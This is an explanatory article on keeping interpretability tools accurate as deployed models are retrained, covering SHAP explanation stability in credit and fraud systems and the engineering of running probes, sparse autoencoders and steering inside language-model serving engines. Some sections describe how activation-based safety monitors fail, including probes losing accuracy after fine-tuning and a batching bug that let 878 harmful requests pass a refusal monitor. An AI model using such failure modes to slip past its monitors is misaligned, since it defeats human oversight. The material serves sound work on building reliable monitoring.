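# Keeping machine learning models interpretable in production and through model updates

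## What does it mean to keep a deployed model interpretable?

An interpretability tool explains why a machine learning model gave a particular output or shows what the model represents internally. Researchers usually build such a tool for one version of a model and test it outside the live system. A deployed model, such as one that scores loan applications or answers customers' questions, runs inside other software and changes over time. Keeping it interpretable means getting the tool to work in that software and making sure the tool's output stays accurate as the model changes.

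When a lender updates its credit model with newer data, the new version can be as accurate as the old one but give different reasons for its decisions. An applicant whom the old version refused mainly for low salary might now be refused mainly for a low bonus, even though nothing in the file has changed. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) simulated how common such switches could be. They generated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income (salary, bonus, overtime, commission and equity) and three unrelated features, and trained 25 models. Of the 6,602 refused applicants, 43.2% had a different top reason depending on the model. The most common switch was between salary and bonus.

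Feature rankings can be much more stable on real data. Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs in 32,581 loans from the lender Lending Club, because the correlated features differed clearly in importance. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), the credit limit ranked first in 96 of 100 models of credit-card default, but one repayment feature ranked anywhere from 15th to 61st.

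The switch also matters legally, because US lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of this duty by the CFPB, the US consumer-finance regulator, requires those reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The salary notice and the bonus notice can both meet this standard, each for its own model, but the applicant still has two different explanations for the refusal of the same file.

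### Why deployed models change

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), non-binding advice for large US banks, covers model development, testing, validation, use and monitoring. If a model no longer performs as expected, the bank may adjust it, recalibrate it or build a new one. The guidance excludes generative AI, though companies also release, monitor and revise language models.

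Prediction models are usually revised because the data change. Ozechi (2025), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, distinguishes two kinds of change. In data drift, the distribution of the inputs, $P(X)$, changes while the relation between inputs and outcome, $P(Y\mid X)$, stays the same. For example, a lender attracts younger applicants, but a missed payment still predicts default as well as before. In concept drift, the relation itself changes, as when fraudsters switch methods and purchases that once seemed harmless become a warning sign.

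Customers can cause the change on purpose. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Kenya, cites a data scientist at a bank who said that a score based on transactions was open to manipulation once customers understood that busy accounts earned higher limits. The bank added other features to prevent this. Sudden shocks can also cause change. *MLOps Monitoring at Scale for Digital Platforms* (2025) describes a platform with separate forecasts for 32 boroughs. Before August 2020, fewer than ten needed retraining on most days, but during the pandemic months that followed, the number rose above twenty fairly often.

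Teams retrain on a fixed schedule, when errors cross a threshold, or when a statistical test detects drift. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compares these three policies, and in all of them the old model keeps serving predictions while the new one is trained and deployed. Retraining costs money, so a team may reasonably keep an ageing model for a while. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) focuses on this trade-off. Practitioners also alert a colleague or go back to an earlier version, according to interviews cited in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026). Some advertising, recommendation and trading systems update on every batch of data. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) treats these systems separately because "when to retrain" is no longer a meaningful question for them.

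A model update, as the term is used from here on, is any change to a deployed model:

- Retraining fits the model again on newer data. Matsuno (2024), in *Backward Compatibility in Attributive Explanation and Enhanced Model Training Method*, formalizes a common case, where the new model learns from the old data plus whatever has arrived since.
- Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a narrower set of data, for example to make a chatbot refuse dangerous requests. LoRA, a cheap form of it, leaves a weight matrix $W$ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with $W + BA$.
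- Compression makes the model cheaper to run. Quantization, the form that matters most here, stores its numbers at lower precision, often 8 or 4 bits each.
- Replacement swaps in a new version, which may share neither weights nor internal layout with the old one.

### The tools

Some models can be understood without a separate tool to explain them. A short decision tree for loan applications might reject anyone with a missed payment in the past year, reject anyone else whose debts exceed half their income, and approve the rest. A loan officer can read the whole tree, and can also read a small linear model, which adds up weighted inputs.

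Most deployed models are too large for that, so companies explain single outputs. A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its share in the output. The best-known kind, the SHAP value, builds on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. For feature $j$ of an input $x$ with $d$ features,

$$\phi_j(x)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v_x(S\cup\{j\})-v_x(S)\bigr].$$

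Here $N$ is the set of all features, and $S$ runs over every group that leaves out $j$, including the empty group. The quantity $v_x(S)$ is the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep the applicant's real values and the others take values from a set of comparison records, called the background data. The bracket is therefore the change in average output when feature $j$ joins the group. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, describe the Shapley construction as revealing the features one at a time and averaging over all orders. The fraction weights each change by the share of the $d!$ orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$.

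Suppose a model predicts default risk from two features, an applicant's card balance and payment history. It predicts 10% on average over the background data, 20% given only the balance, 30% given only the payment history, and 50% given both. The balance adds 10 points if it is revealed first and 20 if it is revealed second, so its SHAP value is the average, 15 points. The payment history adds 20 or 30 points, so its SHAP value is 25. The two values sum to 40 points, the gap between this applicant's prediction and the average prediction. SHAP values always add up in this way.

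A counterfactual explanation instead gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision, such as "with 2,000 less debt, you would have been approved". It is easy to act on, but it can stop being valid when the model is retrained. *ReasonX* (2026) shows this in a small demonstration with two decision trees, trained on two halves of the same census data to imitate retraining. Some contrastive examples from the first tree, those with a capital gain between 5,095.5 and 5,119, no longer worked for the second. Both trees were short enough to read directly, so readability alone does not keep an old explanation valid.

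Researchers can also examine a neural network's activations, the vectors of numbers that its layers compute for each input. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect one property. To detect harmful requests, researchers collect activations $a$ for harmful and harmless prompts and fit a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $\sigma(w\cdot a+b)$, a number between 0 and 1, is high for the harmful ones. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) used such linear probes on two language models, with activations taken from six layers at the end of each prompt.

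Probes are usually scored by AUC, the probability that a probe rates a random positive case above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. Since $w$ is fitted to one version's activations, it can point in the wrong direction after an update. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that standard probes on one model lost roughly 0.08 to 0.10 AUC after fine-tuning, while quantization alone caused no comparable drop.

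A probe finds only the property that someone chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few learned features from a large dictionary,

$$a\approx b+\sum_i f_i(a)\,d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and most of the strengths $f_i(a)$ are zero. Researchers then look at the inputs on which a feature is strong and give it a label. One feature might respond to text about court cases, another to computer code. The labels and the dictionary both come from the activations of one model version.

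### Stability and fidelity

Stability is how little an explanation changes when the model is retrained or updated. Fidelity is how well the explanation matches what the deployed model computes. An explanation can have either one without the other.

If a lender printed "card balance too high" on every refusal, its explanations would be stable, but they would be false for everyone the model refused over missed payments. Keeping old explanations after a model update is a milder version of the same mistake. Ozechi explained a fraud detector's scores, then compared those explanations with fresh ones from detectors retrained on later data. The test replaced the five features that an explanation ranked highest with their median values and measured how far the current detector's score moved. Replacing features from the old explanations moved the score only 72–77% as far as replacing features from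 the fresh ones, but still about 14 to 16 times as far as replacing five random features. The old explanations had become less precise but not worthless. The test covered one dataset and one type of detector, so the percentages may not carry over to others.

The lender's refreshed model is the opposite case, in which the explanation changed but remained faithful to the model. Caraker and colleagues stress that SHAP computes the correct Shapley values for each model. But many models can fit the data about equally well while working differently. Statisticians call this collection of models the Rashomon set. When features are collinear (so strongly correlated that a model can use one in place of another), each retraining can produce a different model from the set. This is how "salary" could be a faithful explanation of the old model and "bonus" of the new one. Such instability is a problem even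 when every explanation is right. Matsuno points out that people who know how the old model behaves tend to find the new one less reliable, and may hesitate to adopt it although it predicts better.

Fidelity is also harder to measure than its definition suggests. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) treats faithfulness and fidelity as the same requirement and compares three measures of it. Sufficiency measures how far the model's score falls when only the features that the explanation picked out are kept; a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when those features are deleted; a large fall is good. Infidelity measures how much the score changes caused by altering the input in many ways differ from the changes that the attributions predict.

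Suppose a classifier marks a review as negative if it contains "awful" or "dreadful", and one review contains both. An explanation that names only "awful" does perfectly on sufficiency but fails on comprehensiveness, because deleting "awful" leaves "dreadful", which keeps the classifier's score high. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of their three measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. A report of unchanged fidelity after an update therefore means little unless the company names the measure it used.

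### When a changed explanation is correct

An explanation should change when the model's reasoning changes, whether or not the world has changed too. If fraudsters switch tactics, a retrained detector ought to rely on different features, and its explanations ought to show that. In the salary and bonus example, only the model's reasoning changed. The new explanation is true of the model, but it would be a mistake to read it as evidence that the applicant or the economy has changed.

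Other changes are artefacts of the explanation method. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model refuses a loan with high confidence. One SHAP run ranks the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A second run, on the same model and applicant, ranks three different features highest: savings, checking account status and credit history. For each of a model's $d$ features, the exact formula uses $2^{d-1}$ groups of the other features, which is more than half a million when $d$ is 20. These SHAP methods therefore work from samples, and different background samples give different answers.

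Hwang and colleagues separated the two sources by retraining the model with the explainer's settings fixed, then redrawing the background data with the model fixed. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on small datasets, and resampling caused more on large ones. A control by Caraker and colleagues on a breast cancer dataset fits that pattern. With one fixed neural network and 50 background records, 11% of feature pairs changed order in more than a tenth of comparisons, and with 200 records, 4% did. Across 20 retrained networks, 87% did. Before blaming an update for a new top reason, a team should rerun the explanation on the old model to see how much it changes without an update.

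Choosing the method with the least variation can produce explanations that are stable but false. Hwang and colleagues tried a method that condenses the background data into a few cluster centres. Its results varied less from run to run, but they could be far from those computed with the full training data.

Explanations can also change because of the comparison group rather than the model or the sampling. Sudjianto and Burakov describe a simulated applicant with a recent serious delinquency who was using 53% of the available revolving credit. When the applicant was compared with a broad group of applicants who narrowly passed, the delinquency was the main reason for the low score. When the applicant was compared with passing applicants who had more similar payment histories and used 27% of their credit on average, revolving credit use became the main reason, although the model and the file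 were the same. A lender that redraws its comparison group at each retraining can change the reasons it gives without noticing.

### Two practical problems

The first problem is integrating explanations into a live service, where a method that works in a researcher's notebook may be too slow or too expensive. In one configuration of the experiments by Hwang and colleagues, explaining 9,000 cases took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or nearly ten seconds per case. Language models present a different obstacle, because probes and SAEs need activations from inside the serving engine (software such as vLLM that handles many users at once) while it is running.

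The second problem is keeping the tool valid once it is running. A tool is stale if a team built it for an earlier model version and it no longer works well on the current one. A stale tool may still produce plausible reasons or alarm scores, and ordinary accuracy monitoring may not catch the problem, since the model can predict as well as before while the tool describes the earlier version. Solving the integration problem can make this one worse, because more decisions, notices and alarms then depend on the tool and go wrong together when an update makes it stale.

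## What makes it hard to add explanations to an existing prediction system?

A prediction system usually turns a customer's or patient's records into features, runs a model on them and returns a score before a deadline. Its designers chose the hardware and wrote the surrounding code to produce only that score. Explanations need extra computing time and data, and they must be readable by people who have never seen the model's features.

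### The cost of exact SHAP values

The exact Shapley formula soon becomes too slow as features are added, because each one doubles the number of groups of features. A model with $d$ features has $2^d$ groups, or about 1.07 billion for 30 features. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves it quickly for every kind of model.

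Exact SHAP values can be computed faster when the model is built from decision trees. Many deployed models for tabular data are ensembles that add up the outputs of hundreds of trees, and Lundberg and colleagues developed TreeSHAP to compute exact SHAP values for them. To find a tree's average output for one group of features, an algorithm can follow the applicant's branch at every split on a feature in the group. At every other split, it takes both branches and weights them by the share of training records that went each way. Repeating this for each group would still take $2^d$ rounds, so TreeSHAP goes through each tree once and tracks what share of the groups reaches each leaf. It keeps separate totals for each group size because the Shapley formula weights groups by size. For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$, the number of steps grows in proportion to $TLD^2$.

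In a model with 500 trees, each with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, a prediction follows one path of six splits per tree, or 500 × 6 = 3,000 comparisons. TreeSHAP takes on the order of 500 × 64 × 6² = 1,152,000 steps, 384 times as many. With 30 features, going through the groups of features one by one would take about $10^{15}$ steps. TreeSHAP therefore makes exact explanations practical, but a service that explains every prediction may still use most of its computing time on explanations. The gap grows with deeper trees. With full trees of depth 12, a prediction takes twice as many comparisons as at depth 6, while TreeSHAP takes 256 times as many steps.

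*Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026) timed TreeSHAP on models that detect attacks on internet-connected devices. Explaining 5,000 records took 1.5 seconds for a gradient-boosted model with 300 trees up to 8 levels deep. It took 701 seconds, or 140 milliseconds per record, for a random forest with 150 trees up to 20 levels deep. The two models were almost equally accurate, but the forest raised false alarms on 0.23% of harmless traffic, against 0.46% for the boosted model. Its explanations also changed less when Tolay altered the inputs slightly. A team that chose the forest for these advantages would need nearly 500 times as much computing time for each explanation. The timings come from one run per model on a single PC, so the ratio may differ elsewhere.

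### Ways to shorten the wait

TreeSHAP works only on tree models. For other models, one common method averages over a random sample of feature orders instead of all of them. In the earlier example of default risk, a single random order gives the card balance either 10 or 20 points instead of the correct 15. The typical error of an average over $n$ orders is $5/\sqrt{n}$ points, so halving the error takes four times as much computation. The typical error is 1 point for 25 orders and half a point for 100.

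Sampling becomes slow when a model has many features. For a kidney-disease model with 333 features, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that reducing the noise to 1% of the tenth-largest feature effect would have taken almost two days of processor time for the dataset. That may be acceptable for a one-off study, but not for a service that has to explain new cases all day.

Some teams compute many explanations in advance with a slow method, then train a second neural network to reproduce them, so that each new explanation takes one quick pass through that network. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) reports results for such an explainer in an anti-money-laundering system that has 200 milliseconds for each decision. The slow method, which tests the effect of changes to a network of payments, took a median of 576 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 milliseconds for the trained explainer.

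The speed-up is clear, but the evidence on fidelity is weak. Across 57 cases, the two methods' top five items overlapped by 0.904 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the correlation between their rankings was practically zero (−0.038). The median case had only one candidate link in the payment network, so both methods had to choose it and high overlap was almost guaranteed. The slow method was also not SHAP, although the same training approach can approximate SHAP values.

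Another option is to return the score first and explain it later. *ChequeMark* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheque-fraud system developed at Royal Bank of Canada. The system scores a batch of clients in two to three seconds, within a ten-second limit. A separate program checks the database every ten seconds for new scores, computes SHAP values for the tree-based parts of the model and uses a language model to turn the results into plain language. If an explanation fails, the program retries up to three times. The fraud officer still has the score if every retry fails. The bank's team used synthetic data and measured speed only in test environments.

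This arrangement suits an internal fraud team better than a lender that must send reasons with a refusal. If the bank replaces the model after producing a score but before explaining it, the program could also explain the new model instead of the one that made the decision. To prevent this, the system has to store the model version with each score and keep the old model available until its explanations are finished.

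Teams can also reserve explanations for the cases that need them most. Tolay tested rules that select predictions by uncertainty or security risk. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless records, rules that covered about 90% of the missed attacks reduced projected computing time by 28–32%. Covering about 95% reduced it by only 15–23%, and the savings were much smaller when attacks made up most of the traffic. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) bases the choice of method on urgency. For a fraud system with a 200-millisecond limit, it rates SHAP as fast enough for live use, keeps counterfactual explanations for disputed transactions and leaves extracting general rules to periodic audits.

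Caching, or storing results for reuse, provides more limited help. ChequeMark caches client profiles and transaction features, which saves an estimated one to two seconds per batch compared with fetching them from the database. A team could also cache finished explanations, but could reuse one only if the same record came back and neither the model nor the background data had changed. The team would therefore have to clear the cached explanations at every model update.

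### Choosing the background data

The choice of background data can change the sign of a SHAP value. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the applicant's value minus the background average. Suppose each missed payment adds 2 points of risk and an applicant has missed three. The missed payments add 4 points if the background data is all applicants, who missed one on average, but subtract 2 if it is only refused applicants, who missed four on average.

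Even after a team has chosen the right population, it usually draws a random sample from it, and the size of that sample matters. In *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a small neural network to predict deaths in intensive care from the public hospital dataset MIMIC-III. They drew 100 background samples of each size and used each sample to explain the same 13,476 cases. The table gives the variance in the size of the SHAP values between samples, summed over all cases.

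| Feature | 100 records | 500 records | 1,000 records |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Platelet count | 325.33 | 49.46 | 23.21 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 271.31 | 44.27 | 24.13 |
| Age | 153.31 | 22.16 | 11.21 |
| Sodium | 60.20 | 6.54 | 2.65 |
| Heart rate | 26.71 | 8.85 | 5.20 |

The SHAP software's documentation suggests that 100 records are enough. When Yuan and colleagues used 1,000 instead, the variance fell by a factor of 5 for heart rate and 23 for sodium, but each explanation took about ten times as long to compute because computing time grows in proportion to the sample. Even with 1,000 records, the exact order of the features still varied, more in the middle of the ranking than at the top or bottom. The study covered one dataset and one network, so other systems may need larger or smaller samples.

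A team can save one sample and use it for every explanation, so that the same record always gets the same result. This hides the variation without removing the error, because every explanation depends on whatever was unusual about that sample. A larger sample reduces the error.

Standard TreeSHAP avoids this choice by computing its averages from the counts of training records at each split. It has no sampling noise, but the background changes whenever the model is retrained. Lundberg and colleagues also developed a version that uses $R$ chosen background records and takes on the order of $TRL$ steps. With the 200 records they used, the 500-tree example needs 6.4 million steps, more than five times as many as standard TreeSHAP.

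Before launch, a hospital may want to check whether explanations are consistent enough to use. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical decision-support systems, measures how often a patient's most important feature is among the three most important for patients overall. A low score can mean that the explanations are erratic, but correct explanations can also produce one. In a mortality model that Lundberg and colleagues studied, blood protein mattered little on average but had a very large effect on the predicted risk of a few people, so explanations that ranked it first for those people were correct.

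### Fitting explanations to the rest of the system

SHAP values describe the columns that the model receives, which may mean little to the people reading the explanations. Tolay's attack detectors use columns such as "IAT", the time between network packets, and "ack_flag_number". A network engineer might understand these, but the owner of a hacked camera probably would not. Better names do not always help. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) reports that a data scientist in healthcare said doctors had no use for a ranking of 200 features when they always looked at the same five things.

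Some of the companies in that study dealt with this before training by choosing features with business analysts or doctors. One bank's engineers and compliance staff also wrote down what each feature meant. A team that adds explanations to an existing system has to work with features that someone else chose, often only for accuracy. It can either translate the feature names or change the features, which means retraining and retesting the model.

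Code that processes inputs before they reach the model also makes explanations harder to add. Tolay's logistic regression came with a separate file that rescales every input. An explainer connected only to the model would show that a value of −1.3 raised the risk, and another program would have to convert that value back into seconds or packets. Many systems also split a category such as occupation into a dozen yes-or-no columns. SHAP values are additive, so a team can sum the values for these columns into one number for occupation, but it needs a record of which columns belong together.

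Missing data are harder to notice. If ChequeMark has no history for a client, it fills the features with zeros and scores the client anyway. An explanation based on those zeros could cite low account activity when the bank has no data. The explanation would be faithful to the model but would mislead the fraud officer unless the system also reports which values were missing.

Explanations are also harder to add when a system combines several models. ChequeMark adds weighted scores from a boosted-tree model, an anomaly detector and a neural network that analyses links between accounts. SHAP explains the first two. For the network, the system measures how strongly each neighbouring account affects the score, on a different scale from SHAP values. An officer therefore gets two kinds of evidence with no common ranking.

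A vendor may not give customers access to a model's internals. TreeSHAP needs the trees, so a customer who can only send in records and receive scores has to use sampling. An explanation that tests 2,000 groups of features against 100 background records would need 200,000 scores. That would take more than three minutes at 1,000 scores per second, and the vendor may charge for each score. The vendor could also replace the model while the customer is collecting these scores.

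Explainers need their own maintenance even when the company has full access to the model. After the model is retrained, TreeSHAP must load the new trees, and a trained explainer needs retraining on fresh examples from the new model. Teams may also have to resample the background data and revise the list that translates column names into plain language. A missed step may not produce an error message, so the explainer needs its own version record.

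### What practitioners report

In a 2020 study, Hong and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies. Many had trouble connecting interpretability tools to their companies' systems. Some tools came from academic projects and were unreliable, some could not be adapted to the company's platform, and others could not handle the amount of data. One participant tried LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction, and got very different results each time. The same participant got more consistent results from SHAP. Participants also wanted to compare new model versions with old ones but had few tools for doing so.

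In *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) later found similar problems in interviews with 14 practitioners from 11 companies, mostly in Germany. Ten said it was hard to explain models to non-technical people, and seven mentioned the lack of standard approaches. One of the seven said that explanations often required "custom implementations" because no ready-made solution existed. Only three named limited resources as a challenge, though six said that explainability could reduce performance or use more computing resources. Two found it difficult to keep explanations relevant as the data changed.

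Nine of the 14 saw a conflict with security or privacy. One said that explaining in detail why a car-insurance claim looked suspicious could help fraudsters avoid detection next time. Seven mentioned a loss of accuracy, but this applies mainly when a company switches to a simpler model. Adding SHAP to an existing model leaves its predictions unchanged.

In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025), 15 people from companies and universities described their work on language applications. Eleven said their current explanation methods were not sufficient for their goals. Their problems included heavy computing and memory use, slow responses and unmaintained software libraries. Most used SHAP, LIME or both, so some of these problems probably apply to tabular systems too.

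All three studies are small, and the researchers recruited participants largely through personal contacts and referrals, so the counts do not show how common each problem is across the industry. The studies still suggest that faster computation would solve only part of the problem. In the study by Habiba and colleagues, more than three times as many people struggled to make explanations understandable as struggled with resources.

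### Using explanations to find data faults

When a deployed model behaves strangely, the cause may lie elsewhere in the system. In an interview with Hong and colleagues, one practitioner described a problem caused by reusing an old model's settings and said the exhausting part was working out which team had to fix it. Explanations can narrow the search by showing which input is causing the trouble.

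Lundberg and colleagues demonstrated this in 2019 with a model that predicts how long hospital procedures will take. They trained it on one year of records and simulated its use over the next three years. They applied SHAP to the model's squared error rather than to its predictions, which measured how much each feature raised or lowered the error on each case. They then plotted these measurements over time.

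Researchers deliberately introduced a fault by swapping the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 two-thirds of the way through the data. The model's overall error did not reveal the swap, but the plot for room 6 changed clearly when the swap began. The plots also revealed two problems the researchers had not introduced. A temporary configuration fault in the medical records caused a spike in the error from the general-anaesthesia feature. The atrial-fibrillation feature improved predictions at first but gradually began to worsen them, because new technology and staffing had changed how long a related heart procedure took.

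This was a retrospective test, so it does not show how quickly a hospital would have noticed the faults in daily use. The model had 2,185 features, and someone would have had to watch the right plot or set up alarms that did not go off falsely too often. The method also needs the true outcome for each case. A hospital learns the length of a procedure the same day, but a lender may wait months to learn whether a borrower defaults.

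For ChequeMark, Xu and colleagues propose more conventional monitoring, which the bank has not yet deployed. It would raise an alert if accuracy fell by more than 5% or if the distribution of an important feature changed. The second check doesn't require outcomes, so it could raise an alert sooner. But it would miss the error if the labels of two equally busy operating rooms were swapped, because each room's share of procedures would stay the same.

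## Why is it hard to read a language model's internals while it serves users?

A language model's activations last only moments, because the software reuses their memory once later layers no longer need them. A bank can explain a credit score hours later by running an explainer on the saved record. A company could similarly save a conversation and run it through a second copy of the language model, but it would pay for the extra computation and discover a harmful answer only after the user had read it. To catch the answer before then, a probe or sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to read the activations while the model generates the answer.

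A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first reads the prompt (prefill) and then writes the answer one token at a time (decoding). In both stages, every token passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. Both blocks add their results to the residual stream, a vector that runs through all the layers. Probes and SAEs often read this vector at one or a few layers.

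In a notebook, a researcher can read a model's activations with a few lines of code by attaching a hook, a small Python function that copies the activations when the model reaches a chosen layer. But serving engines get much of their speed from techniques that make such hooks slow, unreliable or useless.

### How serving techniques get in the way

A GPU works most efficiently on many tokens at once, so a serving engine processes several users' requests together. With continuous batching, it assembles a new batch for every pass through the model, dropping finished requests and adding waiting ones. The engine joins the tokens of all these requests into one long list, according to *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, an engineering report from the interpretability company Goodfire. Suppose Ana has sent a six-token prompt while Ben and Chloe are each waiting for their next token.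 Ana's tokens fill rows 1 to 6, Ben's is in row 7 and Chloe's is in row 8. If Ben's answer then ends, Chloe's next token may be in row 2, which held one of Ana's tokens in the previous pass. A tool that still identifies users by their old rows would attribute Chloe's reading to Ana.

*Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs inside vLLM and uses probes to refuse harmful requests. In one test, the researchers stored probe readings by batch row instead of by request, and did not clear them when a new request took over a row. The probes and thresholds stayed the same, but 904 of 1,704 decisions changed for a monitor that checked after every token, and 878 harmful requests that the correct version had refused went through. A second monitor, which recorded whether each planned check had taken place, refused the affected requests instead.

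Engines also change which tokens each forward pass processes. Chunked prefill splits a long prompt over several passes, so its activations arrive in pieces. Prefix caching saves the results for text that many requests share, such as a company's standing instructions to its chatbot, and skips those tokens next time. A tool that averages activations over the whole prompt would miss the skipped tokens. Zhang and colleagues read activations only at the prompt's last token, which vLLM always computes.

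CUDA graphs create a different problem by preventing ordinary Python hooks from running. A GPU runs a model as a long series of small programs called kernels, which the CPU normally launches one by one. During decoding, each kernel finishes so quickly that launching them can take a large share of the total time, as *Foundry* (2026) explains. Engines therefore record the series as a graph at start-up and replay it with a single launch. *Breaking the Ice* (2026), a study of vLLM's start-up time, notes that the engine has to record a separate graph for each batch size. A replay repeats the same kernels with the same array sizes and memory addresses, and runs no Python. A team can turn the graphs off and use "eager" mode, but this slows every request, including those nobody wants to inspect. Zhang and colleagues used a Python hook in eager mode on a model with 4 billion parameters and got only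 35–49% of vLLM's normal throughput.

FlashAttention discards the attention scores that some monitoring tools need. Each score sets how much a token draws from an earlier one, and tools can use the scores to detect hallucinations or malicious prompts. A full table of scores for 16,000 tokens has 256 million entries for each attention head, and a layer has many heads. To avoid storing this table, FlashAttention computes the scores in small blocks in the GPU's fast on-chip memory and discards each block after using it to update the output. The output is exact, but the scores never reach the GPU's main memory, where a tool could read them.

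Tools that read the model's internals also take up GPU memory that could otherwise hold the KV cache. In this cache, the engine stores a key vector and a value vector for each token in every layer. Later tokens use these vectors in attention, so the model does not have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new token. The memory available for the cache limits how many requests the engine can handle at once, so a tool that uses GPU memory can lengthen the queue even for users it does not monitor.

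### Compiling the tool into the graph

One way to avoid the CUDA graph problem is to add the tool before the engine records the graph. *ORIGAMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) does this in vLLM. A developer writes a short description of what the tool computes, at which layers and under what condition. One example compares the activation at layer 12 with a stored direction and, if the two are similar enough, adds a "refusal" direction at layers 15 to 23. Changing activations like this is called steering. ORIGAMI's compiler inserts kernels for the comparison and the steering, and vLLM records them along with the model's own kernels. The result of the comparison stays in GPU memory, so the steering kernels can read it without involving the CPU.

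ORIGAMI can apply different tools for different users while running the same graph for all of them. It keeps a table with one bit for each pair of request and tool, and updates the table before every pass. Each tool's kernels check the table and act only on the rows of requests that should get the tool. The table always has the same address, so updating it does not require changing the graph.

An operator can also switch a tool off for everyone by disabling its kernels in the recorded graph, which takes microseconds. Without this, the operator would have to restart vLLM, which took 28 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B and 60 seconds for larger models such as Qwen3-32B. Recording graphs took about 70% of that time, and the restart erased the KV caches of unfinished requests. Fast switching is useful when a company wants to run a compute-heavy check only on suspicious requests, or needs different probes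 for different traffic, as Google found with Gemini.

Blum and colleagues tested nine tools, including probes, steering methods and a jailbreak detector, on up to four models with 8 to 123 billion parameters. They split most models over two GPUs and the largest over eight. Each run sent 250 prompts as fast as the engine would accept them, with 512 tokens in and 128 out. Throughput fell by 1.84% on average. Steering every layer reduced it the most, and a probe on a single layer was among the tools that reduced it least. One model ran slightly faster with some tools than without them. The researchers traced this to a chance change in memory layout, so very small differences between tools mean little.

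The differences were much larger in the comparison with research software. Steering a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B increased the average delay between tokens by 154% with NNsight and 443% with TransformerLens, two popular research libraries, but by only 1.2% with ORIGAMI. If tokens normally arrived every 20 milliseconds, they would arrive every 51 milliseconds with NNsight, 109 with TransformerLens and 20.2 with ORIGAMI. Most of this gap comes from eager execution, which runs without CUDA graphs, rather than from steering itself.

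*EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes a steering framework built on vLLM and reports speeds 10.8 to 22.3 times those of earlier frameworks. But when Blum and colleagues ran four tools on it in eager mode, the delay between tokens was 148–510% higher than with plain vLLM. EasySteer can also run simple steering inside the CUDA graph, and in that mode its overhead was close to ORIGAMI's. A company choosing a tool should therefore compare its speed with that of the engine alone, since a tool much faster than research software can still make a service slow.

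Small slowdowns also add up. With six tools running at once on Llama-3.1-8B, the engine processed 6,815 tokens per second. Its speed rose to 7,435 tokens per second as the researchers switched the tools off one at a time.

For tools that need attention scores, ORIGAMI replaces FlashAttention with a variant called FlashInspect, which saves only the scores above a threshold $\tau$. Each token's scores add up to 1, so at most $1/\tau$ of them can exceed the threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, FlashInspect saves at most ten scores per token, however long the prompt is.

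The kernel cannot compute the final scores until it has processed every block, because each score is a share of a total that keeps growing. As the total grows, earlier shares can only shrink. If the threshold is 10%, a token with 30% of the attention so far might end with 5%, but one that is already below 10% will stay below it. FlashInspect therefore keeps every score that is above the threshold when it first appears, and removes those that have fallen below it at the end. On prompts of about 16,000 tokens, it increased the delay between tokens by 4.9%, compared with 22.7% for computing the scores a second time.

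### The cost of running an SAE

A linear probe on a 4,096-dimensional activation needs 4,096 weights and an offset, or about 8 kilobytes at two bytes per number. An SAE needs far more. It has an encoder matrix, which turns the activation into feature strengths, and a decoder matrix, which holds the feature directions and rebuilds the activation. With 65,536 features, the two matrices take

$$2\times 65{,}536\times 4{,}096\times 2\ \text{bytes}=1{,}073{,}741{,}824\ \text{bytes}\approx 1.07\ \text{GB}.$$

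A tool that only reads feature strengths can leave out the decoder and use half as much.

This memory would otherwise hold the KV cache. For each token, Llama-3.1-8B stores a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each in every one of its 32 layers. At two bytes per number, that is 131,072 bytes per token. The full SAE therefore takes up the space of 8,192 tokens, enough for twelve requests of the length that Blum and colleagues used in their main tests.

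An SAE also adds a large multiplication for every token. In the ORIGAMI tests, one SAE on one layer increased the delay between tokens by 2.6–9.1%, depending on the model. SAEs on five layers increased it by 13.5–42.8% and reduced throughput by up to 29.9%. Compiling the tool into the graph avoids the slowdown from eager mode but not the time the SAE's own computation takes.

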